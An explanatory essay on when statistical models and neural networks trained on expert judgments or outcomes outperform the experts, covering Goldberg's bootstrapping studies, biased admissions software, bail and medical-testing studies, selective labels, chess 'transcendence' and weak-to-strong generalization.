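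The Oregon admissions data are often cited for the same point. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, compared with 0.38 for a fitted formula and 0.48 for equal weights on three cues (test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college). But the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, compared with 111 for the formulas, because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The faculty also rated only students whom the committee had admitted, which narrows the range of the committee's ratings more than the range of any single cue. A narrower range lowers a correlation, so the committee may have been quite a bit better than 0.19 suggests.

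*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used much better data, from 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests, group discussions and simulated office work. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then on overall fit for the job. The outcome to be predicted was the supervisor's later rating of the person's work.

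Yu and Kuncel kept the seven ratings and replaced only the final step. In one simulation, they drew a random set of positive weights and used it for every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate to imitate an assessor with no consistent policy. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

| | Company A | Company B, 1980–1988 | Company B, 1989–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
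| Assessors' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B every one of the 10,000 random formulas beat the assessors, in both samples. At Company A 77% of them did. The assessors there were nearly as accurate as equal weights, so results clearly vary between workplaces. At Company B the assessors did hardly better than weights that changed with every candidate. (For the earlier sample, Yu and Kuncel also report that the changing weights won in only 8% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with two averages of 0.16. One of those figures is probably wrong.)

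The study compares ways of combining cues and doesn't include models of the assessors. In the earlier Company B sample, 23 assessors shared 195 candidates, so the inconsistency in the overall ratings comes from differences between assessors as well as each assessor's own lapses. The random formulas also depended on experts, because all seven cues were the assessors' ratings.

For the foundation that wants to grade proposals, this suggests asking reviewers for separate scores on method, feasibility and importance, then combining them with a formula. The rubrics in current language-model training follow a similar plan. Dawes's result doesn't readily extend to a network that reads raw proposals, though. His random weights worked because someone had already chosen a short list of relevant cues and specified whether each counted for or against. A network trained on reviewers' scores has to learn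 that list from the scores.

### Modeling one expert or averaging several

Averaging several experts' judgments also removes noise. In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 psychologists' judgments (0.35) beat both the typical model (0.31) and a model fitted to that average (0.33).

The lens model equation shows why modeling the average didn't help. Averaging raised Rs from 0.77 to 0.89, which left much less inconsistency for a formula to remove. It also raised C from 0.08 to 0.13, because averaging cancels individual psychologists' lapses but keeps insights that several of them share. Fitting a formula to the average therefore gained about 0.04 in accuracy from consistency and lost about 0.05 by leaving out those shared insights.

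It doesn't take 29 people to match a model. If judges have a typical validity of r and any two of them correlate at q, the average of k judges has a validity of about

r·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)·q)).

The rise from 0.28 to 0.35 implies that the judgments of two of Goldberg's psychologists typically correlated at about 0.63. At that correlation, averaging two psychologists' judgments would give a validity of 0.31, the same as the typical model of one psychologist.

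Using a model takes less expert time than averaging experts' ratings. Averaging all 29 psychologists over 861 patients took about 25,000 ratings, and every new patient would need another 29, while a formula needs no more ratings once it exists. Goldberg recommends averaging where experts' time is inexpensive or a small gain in accuracy is very important. Otherwise he suggests modeling either the average or the judge who agrees with it most closely. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group. Models of those who disagreed were either much better or much worse, and there is no way to know which without outcomes. With only a few judges, modeling their average might still help because the average contains more noise, but Goldberg knew of no study that settled this.

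### Knowledge that a weighted sum can't hold

Some expert knowledge is about how cues combine. In the foundation's kidney proposal, 40 patients would be plenty to detect a large effect but far too few to detect a small one. A statistician considers the effect size when judging the number of patients, but a weighted sum adds the same amount for 40 patients in every proposal. Where such knowledge is valid and important, the expert should outperform the model.

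The models' largest losses in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection come from a 1963 study by Grebstein. Ten clinicians and five students estimated people's IQs from 30 profiles of scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The models trailed the clinicians by 0.17 and 0.14 in two comparisons, and the students by 0.19. Under the lens model, losses that large are possible only if the part of the judgments that the models missed correlated with IQ.

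The models lost by even more to the students than to the clinicians, so clinical insight is a doubtful explanation for the clinicians' win. Thirty profiles are also very few for a formula with ten cues. Everyone judged the same 30 people, so a chance match between a common way of reading the profiles and those people's IQs would show up for every judge. In the 1955 study of the same kind of task, with 78 patients, models beat the clinicians by 0.05. Grebstein's study shows that a model can lose clearly, but one small study isn't enough to show that nonlinear expertise was the cause.

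Dawes offers a reason why such losses are rare. Most useful cues predict in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. Better test scores, for example, predict better grades for nearly everyone. A weighted sum approximates almost any rule of that kind, and measurement error improves the approximation. Suppose students succeed only if their ability and motivation both exceed some threshold. If tests measured both perfectly, the best prediction would jump at the threshold, and a weighted sum would fit it badly. With imperfect tests, a student who scores just below the threshold may actually be above it, so the best prediction rises gradually, and the boundary between likely success and likely failure becomes closer to a straight line.

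### Information the model never receives

Meehl described another way a formula can fail. A man goes to the cinema so regularly that a formula gives a probability close to 1 that he will go tonight. Anyone who learned that he had just broken his leg would overrule the formula, which has no cue for broken legs because they are so rare. Psychologists now call any rare fact that overrides the usual evidence a "broken-leg cue".

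Experts can use facts that no cue records, but this advantage seems to be smaller than they think. Yu and Kuncel point out that such facts are rare by definition, so an expert has few chances to use them and many chances to err. People also tend to see them where they don't exist. If 10 of 1,000 proposals have a fatal flaw that no cue records, a reviewer who catches all ten but also sees such a flaw in 5% of the sound ones will wrongly reject about 50. That may still be worthwhile if funding a flawed project is far worse than missing a good one. Yu and Kuncel's assessors may well have had such extra information, from résumés and from meeting the candidates, and they still did worse than a formula that weights the cues equally.

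More often, the formula lacks information because a person has to perceive the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth separate tasks in which researchers gave judges the value of each cue from tasks in which judges had to infer it. Models gained 0.10 when judges received the values and 0.05 when they had to infer them. C was also higher when judges inferred the values, 0.13 against 0.03, which suggests that they were using information the researchers had left out of the formulas. Among tasks with more than three cues, judges who inferred the values were more accurate than judges who received them, with validities of 0.62 and 0.46. These were different tasks with different people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a case in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review. Seven meteorologists read radar scans to judge the chance of hail, and models of their judgments did 0.01 worse than the meteorologists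 themselves.

In such tasks the formula can't fully replace the expert, because someone still has to look at the slide or scan and produce the numbers the formula uses.

### Judges who are already consistent

As Rs approaches 1, the model's judgments become the same as the judge's and its advantage disappears. Weather forecasters may be the clearest example. Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study in which two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall, between 149 and 178 times for each of four tasks. The models' advantage was 0.00 in all four. Karelaia and Hogarth describe the forecasters' performance as "incredibly accurate", and very accurate judgments can't contain much noise.

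The task probably explains part of this result, since half of these forecasters were students. Tomorrow's temperature is far more predictable than a patient's diagnosis. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges in the field studies they reviewed were more consistent when the criterion was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. They found no such relation in laboratory studies.

Libby thought he had found another group of experts who could not be beaten by models of their own judgments. In a study published in 1976, he gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios, which they had asked for, for each of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly (74%), and the models of their judgments classified 43.3 (72%). The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers beat their models. Libby suggested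 that this happened because the officers were highly skilled and bankruptcy is an unusually reliable criterion.

Goldberg reanalyzed the data in the same year and reached the opposite result. Many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, with most firms close together and a few far away. A weighted sum gives a firm with ten times the usual ratio ten times the credit, while a loan officer probably regards both "very high" and "extremely high" as good. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to follow a bell curve and refitted the models, and 72% of them then beat the officers they imitated. Kaufmann and Wittmann report the average gain as 0.03.

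The way Libby scaled the cues largely explained what had looked like expert knowledge that a formula couldn't capture. The same could be true of other studies with a high C. Goldberg's rescaling didn't use the bankruptcies, so it didn't give the models an unfair advantage, although he chose it after seeing Libby's result. The officers don't look hard to beat under either scaling. Dawes notes that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 48 of the firms correctly (80%), and only nine of the 43 officers did better. He seems to have chosen that ratio after the outcomes were known, which somewhat inflates its accuracy.

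### Mistakes that all the judges share

Neither averaging nor modeling removes a bias that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning about this from Cronbach and Gleser, who were discussing the use of computers to reproduce personnel decisions. They expected the computer to be more accurate than the people because it would smooth out lapses of attention and, with several judges, each one's quirks. But if the judges had "common misconceptions" about the value of some piece of information, the computer would weight it wrongly too.

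A formula modeled on experts' judgments can even apply their shared mistakes more consistently than they do. If reviewers tend to favor famous universities, for example, a tired reviewer will occasionally forget to, but the formula will give those universities the same advantage every time.

Goldberg's psychologists show how much such mistakes can lower validity. The formula for averages implies that averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of psychologists like them would give a validity of only about 0.35, which the 29 had already reached. The best weighted sum of the same 11 scales reached 0.46. The formula fitted to the group's average rating still had weights well off the best ones, with a G of 0.72. More ratings from the same kind of psychologist would have reproduced the group's weights more exactly without bringing them closer to the best ones.

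## What changes when a model learns from real outcomes instead of expert opinions?

Goldberg proposed modeling a judge only when outcomes are unavailable. When they are available, he thought researchers should fit a formula to them and leave people to work as scientists, looking for new cues and better ways to combine them. His data support fitting to outcomes, since the formula fitted to the patients' diagnoses had a validity of 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist.

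The benefit of learning from outcomes depended on how far off the psychologists' weights were. In a sample of 181 patients, the formula fitted to diagnoses reached 0.55, while the typical model of a psychologist reached only 0.13. Fitting 11 weights to so few patients inflates the 0.55, but the standard correction lowers it only to about 0.51. In a sample of 92 patients, the formula reached 0.45 after the same correction, compared with 0.42 for the typical model of a psychologist. Learning from outcomes would have gained very little there because the psychologists' weights were already fairly good.

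Researchers have since compared experts with outcomes in medicine and law, using much larger data sets and replacing weighted sums with neural networks and other machine-learning models.

### A program that copied an admissions panel

A model that imitates expert judgments can inherit the experts' biases. In the 1970s a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants, and adjusted it until its scores matched the selection panel's with a correlation of 90 to 95%. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the program marked applicants down for being women or for having names that looked non-European. As many as 60 people a year may have missed out on an interview because of it.

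The program learned to do this from the panel's past decisions. Testing it against more of those decisions would have shown that it was an excellent model by the panel's own standard. But the program made the prejudice easier to prove, because staff who examined it could see how many points each applicant lost.

Fitting the program to students' later exam results would have removed the penalties only if women and students with non-European names did as well as everyone else in those exams, which depends on whether the examiners were fair. The school also had no exam results for the applicants it had rejected.

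### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 by looking for features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. These grades often don't match how much the knee hurts. *Absence of pain in subjects with advanced radiographic knee osteoarthritis* compares three groups of people, two in Korea and one in the United States. Among people with the worst grade, 24% and 31% in the two Korean groups reported no pain, compared with 6% in the American group.

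In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same knee X-ray grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage that the grading system ignores. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*. They trained a neural network to predict a patient's pain score for a knee from its X-ray.

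According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, Pierson and colleagues trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295. The patients were 45 to 79 years old and had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it.

The researchers first measured the gap in average pain between Black patients and other patients, then measured it again among patients with equal severity, as judged by either the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction. The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's prediction for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

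So the X-rays apparently contained information about pain that the grades left out. Training a network only to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for finding that information. This matters for treatment because doctors use severity when deciding who should get a knee replacement.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The grade has only five levels, while the network can give any score, so some of its advantage may come from finer measurement. Networks can also often identify a patient's race from an X-ray, as Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022. A network that did this could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong in their knees. That would also shrink the unexplained gap, so the 43% figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

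The network learned what mattered for pain from patients' reports, but during training it also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for. The experts' labels for those features helped teach it what to see.

If the aim is to help people live normally, their pain seems at least as relevant as the grade, though some doctors might object that pain is the wrong criterion because it is subjective and the grade describes the joint itself. In the Korean and American data, people with the worst grade and no pain gave much the same answers as people without osteoarthritis on most items of a general health questionnaire.

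### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this only on whether they predicted the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 such decisions from New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear, using each defendant's charge, criminal record and age.

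Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In simulations, following the model's ranking would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also found versions of the policy that achieved such gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

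They then repeated Goldberg's comparison by training another model on the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. This model did better than the judges, but not as well as the model trained on outcomes. The order was the same in Goldberg's data.

The result is more striking here because the judges, who saw the defendants and heard the lawyers, had more information than the model. If they had used that information well, replacing them with a model of their usual practice should have made the decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moved judges away from their usual practice, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

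Judges may have aims besides getting people back to court. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that distinguishes mistaken predictions from different priorities. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behavior. The test couldn't establish this for the other judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his view that replacing judges entirely "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

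### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The tests are expensive and some carry risks, but missing a heart attack can be fatal. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model on the records of a large American hospital to predict what a test would find. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions in 246,265 visits.

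The doctors both overtested and undertested. They tested many patients whose records already showed that a test was very unlikely to find anything. They also sent home, without a test, some patients the model rated as high-risk, and a number of these patients later had heart attacks or died.

Finding both errors helps explain their cause. If hospitals overtested only because they are paid for each test, doctors should still have tested the riskiest patients first. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think the doctors misjudged who was at risk, apparently because they used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

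The doctors might have had good reasons, not shown in the records, for not testing some patients. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts where doctors tested more with shifts where they tested less, since patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during a shift with more testing were less likely to die later, though more testing made no clear difference for patients as a whole.

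A model trained to imitate these doctors would presumably learn to focus on chest pain too. It would miss the high-risk patients with less typical symptoms, because sending them home would be labeled as correct in its training data.

### When decisions hide the outcomes

The bail model could learn only from released defendants, because defendants held in jail have no chance to miss court. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. It arises whenever earlier decision makers determine which outcomes can be observed.

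Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge notices that 60 of them brought family members who promise to get them to trial. The judge releases those 60 and jails the other 40. Six of the 60 (10%) fail to appear. Of the 40 in jail, 20 would have failed to appear, but nobody finds this out.

A model trained on the released defendants estimates a 10% risk for people with this file. It has no data on their families, so it gives all 100 the same low score. If the court relied on that score and released everyone, it would expect 10 failures but get 26.

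Testing the model on new cases wouldn't reveal the error if judges had released those defendants too. The model would predict that 10% would fail to appear, and 10% would. Collecting ten times as many of these cases would only make people more confident in the wrong number.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around part of the problem. Some New York judges were much more lenient than others, but the courts scheduled cases in a way that gave them similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and treat the ten that the model rates riskiest as if they had been jailed. The lenient judge actually released the remaining 80, so the court knows what they all did, and their outcomes can be compared fairly with those of the 80 released by the stricter judge.

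In this test, the model could match the stricter judges' reduction in failures to appear while jailing only about half as many additional people. But the test covers only decisions to jail more people than a lenient judge would, so it can't show that releasing someone whom even the lenient judges jailed would be safe.

The larger reductions, of 24.7% and 41.9%, depend on releasing some of the defendants whom judges jailed. Those defendants' outcomes are missing, so Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, then checked how the results changed under more pessimistic assumptions. In the example above, this assumption would assign a 10% risk to people whose real risk was 50%. The two figures are therefore less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

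Another common remedy is to give extra weight to the rare outcomes that appear. If judges release one in 20 defendants of some kind, the one who is released can count 20 times. This works only if the file contains everything that influenced the decision, which it didn't in the example with the families, and if judges release at least a few people of every kind. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that the second condition easily fails when experts know their field well, because they may always make the same decision about some cases, which leaves nothing to reweight.

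Missing outcomes can sometimes be found another way. An untested patient has no test result, but a later heart attack usually appears in the hospital's records. A foundation could look for work that its rejected applicants completed with other money. It could also fund a few rejected proposals at random, which would give it unbiased outcomes, though some of those projects would probably be worse than the ones it normally funds. Courts and hospitals have much less freedom to run such experiments.

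### When the outcome is the wrong one

A complete record can still measure the wrong thing. Many American health systems offer extra help, such as appointments with dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated illnesses. Some chose these patients using a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year. Cost is easy to measure and is generally higher for sicker people.

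Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019) that this algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients whose scores were just high enough to enter the program automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

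The label was the actual cost of care and included no opinions about individual patients. The bias came from who had received care in the past, and checking the predictions against actual costs could not reveal it. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses to compare with the scores.

Researchers trained models on the same data with different labels. About 14% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black when the model predicted cost, compared with about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

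Doctors could consider patients who fell short of the automatic cutoff, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias. This may be partly because they saw the algorithm's score.

Child protection has a similar difficulty. When someone calls a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether to send a social worker to the home. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a setting where models help with this decision by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from the family. Removal usually means the child was in danger. But many children at risk stay at home while their family gets other help, and they get the same label as children who were safe.

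Such a label can also change what people try to do. If hotline workers start to favor cases that are likely to end in a child's removal from home, children whom other kinds of help would have protected may get fewer visits. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that families may come to see the agency as an adversary, since most of its visits would end in removal.

Outcomes can mislead even when they measure the right thing, because experts' actions affect them. If a social worker's visit makes a home safer, the record shows that the child came to no harm, and a model may classify the visit as unnecessary. In a well-known example from 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they had treated those patients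 more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent asthma patients away without the care that had lowered their risk of death.

In that case the experts' decisions contained knowledge that the outcomes hid.

### Learning from both kinds of label

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to combine the two sources by using the experts' decision as the label where experts reliably agree and the recorded outcome everywhere else. But usually only one hotline worker has assessed each call, so the method has to estimate agreement indirectly.

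De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the workers' decisions. They then form an agreed group from the calls where the prediction is nearly certain, such as a 95% chance that a worker would send someone. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen, workers really did send someone in about 95% of such cases, even if the model poorly describes how they think. An uncertain prediction may only mean that the model is bad, so De-Arteaga and colleagues leave those calls out of the agreed group without concluding that workers disagree.

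High certainty could also come from a single person. If one worker takes nearly all the calls on Saturday nights, the model may be learning that worker's habits. So for each worker, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate how much a prediction would change if that worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They rank the workers from most to least influential and take the average rank, weighted by influence:

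average rank = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + k·s_k) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k),

where s₁ is the size of the largest influence and s_k the smallest. With four equally influential workers, the result is 2.5. If one worker has all the influence, it is 1. A low value suggests that the apparent agreement is really one person's opinion, and the method discards such cases.

The final model then learns from the mixed labels. In the hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found children whom workers consistently treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals rated lower. Their method significantly improved precision for these cases, meaning a larger share of the cases it flagged were truly high-risk. They also propose a version that leaves the cases workers agree on to people and makes predictions only for the rest.

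This approach fills some of the gaps left by selective labels. If workers always dismiss a certain kind of call, nobody learns the outcome, but the method can still use the workers' decision. It should work best where experts can recognize a need directly and the recorded outcome is known to miss it. For example, a nurse may easily see that a patient needs extra help even if that patient has cost the hospital little.

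The method works badly when experts share a mistake. Its check on individual influence removes one worker's prejudice, but it can't distinguish a prejudice that all the workers share from knowledge. At St George's, the panel's decisions were consistent enough for a program to reproduce them almost perfectly, so the method might well have accepted the penalties as expertise. It could do more damage in the heart attack study. If nearly all doctors sent home a certain kind of high-risk patient, the method would replace the record of those patients' later heart attacks with the doctors' shared decision, and the model would do worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

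De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't show whether experts who agree are right. They suggest checking whether the agreed decisions treat demographic groups differently. A difference could be a warning sign, but it could also reflect how risk actually varies between the groups. If the groups are treated equally, the check wouldn't reveal a mistake about something else, such as chest pain.

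A more direct check is to collect outcomes for a random sample of the cases on which experts agree. For example, an agency could visit 100 randomly chosen homes that its workers would always dismiss. If 5% of the children in such homes were in danger and a visit could detect it, the agency would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

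## How can a neural network that imitates people become better than they are?

Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists by leaving out the psychologists' noise. A neural network can also learn the parts of a judgment that a weighted sum drops, but that flexibility can let it copy the expert's noise too. Whether it outperforms the people it imitates depends on how it picks its answers and on whether those people make the same mistakes as one another.

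### Sampling an answer or taking the most likely one

A language model learns a probability for every possible answer, unlike a formula, which gives one number per case. Suppose 70% of reviewers would fund a certain kind of proposal and 30% would reject it. Training penalizes the model more when it gives a lower probability to a reviewer's actual answer, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 70% and 30%. If we then draw its answers at random using those probabilities, it rejects about 30% of these proposals, as the reviewers did.

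Developers can change this with a setting called temperature, τ. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the 70% becomes 84%, and at 0.1 it becomes more than 99.9%. Near zero, the model always gives the answer that most reviewers would have given, so a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the people in the training data.

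Voting helps a lot when people make mistakes independently. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 25 judges, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Now suppose that on 20 of every 100 questions all the judges believe the same falsehood. To be right 70% of the time overall, each must be right on 87.5% of the other 80 questions. A majority of three gets 95.7% of those 80 right and none of the 20, or 76.6% in total. Adding more judges cannot raise the total above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy when a misconception is common but not universal. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three has a 35% chance, and a larger panel does worse still.

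### Chess players rated below 1000

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when an imitator can outperform the best of the experts who produced its training data. The theory assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any pattern, and experts who are each equally likely to have answered any given question. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities. If we sample from them at a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. This proves Verma's claim that a copy never overtakes the original under these conditions.

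Zhang and colleagues proved that a model trained to imitate experts beats the best of them at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always choosing the model's most likely answer beats that expert. They give two cases in which the model is certain to win. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes answers at random. In the other, several experts are each perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, and the test covers more than one area.

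The effect can be large. For example, one player might find the best move in a chess position 45% of the time and otherwise blunder with a bishop, while another finds it 45% of the time and otherwise blunders with a rook. A model trained on both gives the best move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. At a low enough temperature, it almost always plays the best move, although both players usually miss it. A model trained on only one of them would almost always blunder at that temperature.

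To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on Lichess games between players below a rating limit. The training text contained the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points. At higher temperatures, the models did not surpass the players they were trained on.

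Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In 100 games by the model with the limit of 1000, the researchers used the chess program Stockfish to compare the model's low-temperature moves with moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, and by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a key moment, and if different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes the blunders.

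The model with a rating limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. As support, they found that players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in common positions, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation is that a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. Training the same network on the games of much stronger players would help to tell the two explanations apart.

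Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Choosing specialists and combining what they know

Most people know little about tax law or kidney disease, so voting can't explain why one chatbot can answer questions about both. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about a large set of made-up facts, so that a pretrained model couldn't already know the answers.

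| How the model improves | What the training data must contain | Accuracy in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Many people who answer the same questions and err in different ways | Over 80%, from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Choosing the right specialist | People who write more about what they know | Close to 100%, from enough experts who each knew 1% or 10% |
| Combining knowledge | Examples of how facts fit together | 34% to over 60%, on questions no single expert could answer |

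The noise result is possible even though each expert was wrong about 80% of the facts. About 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer to any given question, while the other 80 were split among many wrong answers. The right answer was therefore often the most common one, even when far fewer than half the experts gave it. When Abreu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

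Choosing the right specialist works even when most people share a misconception, if the people who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a statistician is right 90% of the time about statistics and 50% of the time about kidneys, and a kidney specialist is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from what it read is right 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), so it beats both of them even without a low temperature. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If the two wrote equally about both subjects, the model would be right 70% of the time, and if they wrote mostly about each other's subject, it would do worse than either.

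In the experiments, the simulated experts wrote mostly about what they knew. In real writing, popular subjects also attract many confident people who know little. Selection should therefore work better for a specialized subject like kidney pathology than for a popular one like diets.

Combining knowledge from different experts proved harder. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each of which some expert knew. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer. Rephrasing the separate facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because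 each step was then a question some expert could answer.

These models combined facts that people already had. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A capable model can also learn from a teacher that is worse at the task. Researchers study this because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the best-known early experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels produced by much weaker models. GPT-4 consistently did better than the models that had labeled its training data.

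Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. GPT-4 then came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. With the weak labels alone, its performance stayed far below its full ability. The researchers attribute the gains to pretraining, where GPT-4 had already learned the relevant ability from many other sources, so the labels only had to bring it out.

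EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later found the same effect across 21 language datasets, using a small Qwen model and the larger Llama 3 8B. Most of the changes the group tried did not strengthen the effect, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of a consistent benefit.

Researchers often measure progress by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on true labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. A team of nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost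 of about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates what one could achieve without true labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, a score that depends on true labels. The search for a good method therefore used true labels, even though each student learned without them. Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on other tasks, and one worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they tried one of the best methods on a larger production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

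### When does the student copy the teacher's errors?

Suppose a weak grader labels 10,000 proposals and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If the errors are random, a student trained on those labels can reproduce them only by memorizing the proposals, which has little effect on how it grades new ones. But a bias, such as rejecting every proposal from a small university, is a simple rule that the student can easily learn, so the bias persists, as it did in Goldberg's formulas.

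Mathematical work on simple models reaches a similar conclusion. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that a student can filter out much of the random variation in its teacher's labels. But when the teacher's structure cannot represent part of the truth, the student's performance is limited, and matching the teacher requires discarding things the student could have learned.

Training time also matters, because a flexible student that trains long enough may fit even the teacher's random errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks, where wider networks are stronger. For one simple kind of target, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. For other targets and stopping times, the student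 gains less or nothing.

In other explanations, the student has more capacity than the teacher or a stronger penalty on complicated solutions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a student with neither advantage that trains until it fits its labels exactly. It still can't copy the teacher completely, because it is trained on the teacher's answers to only a limited number of examples.

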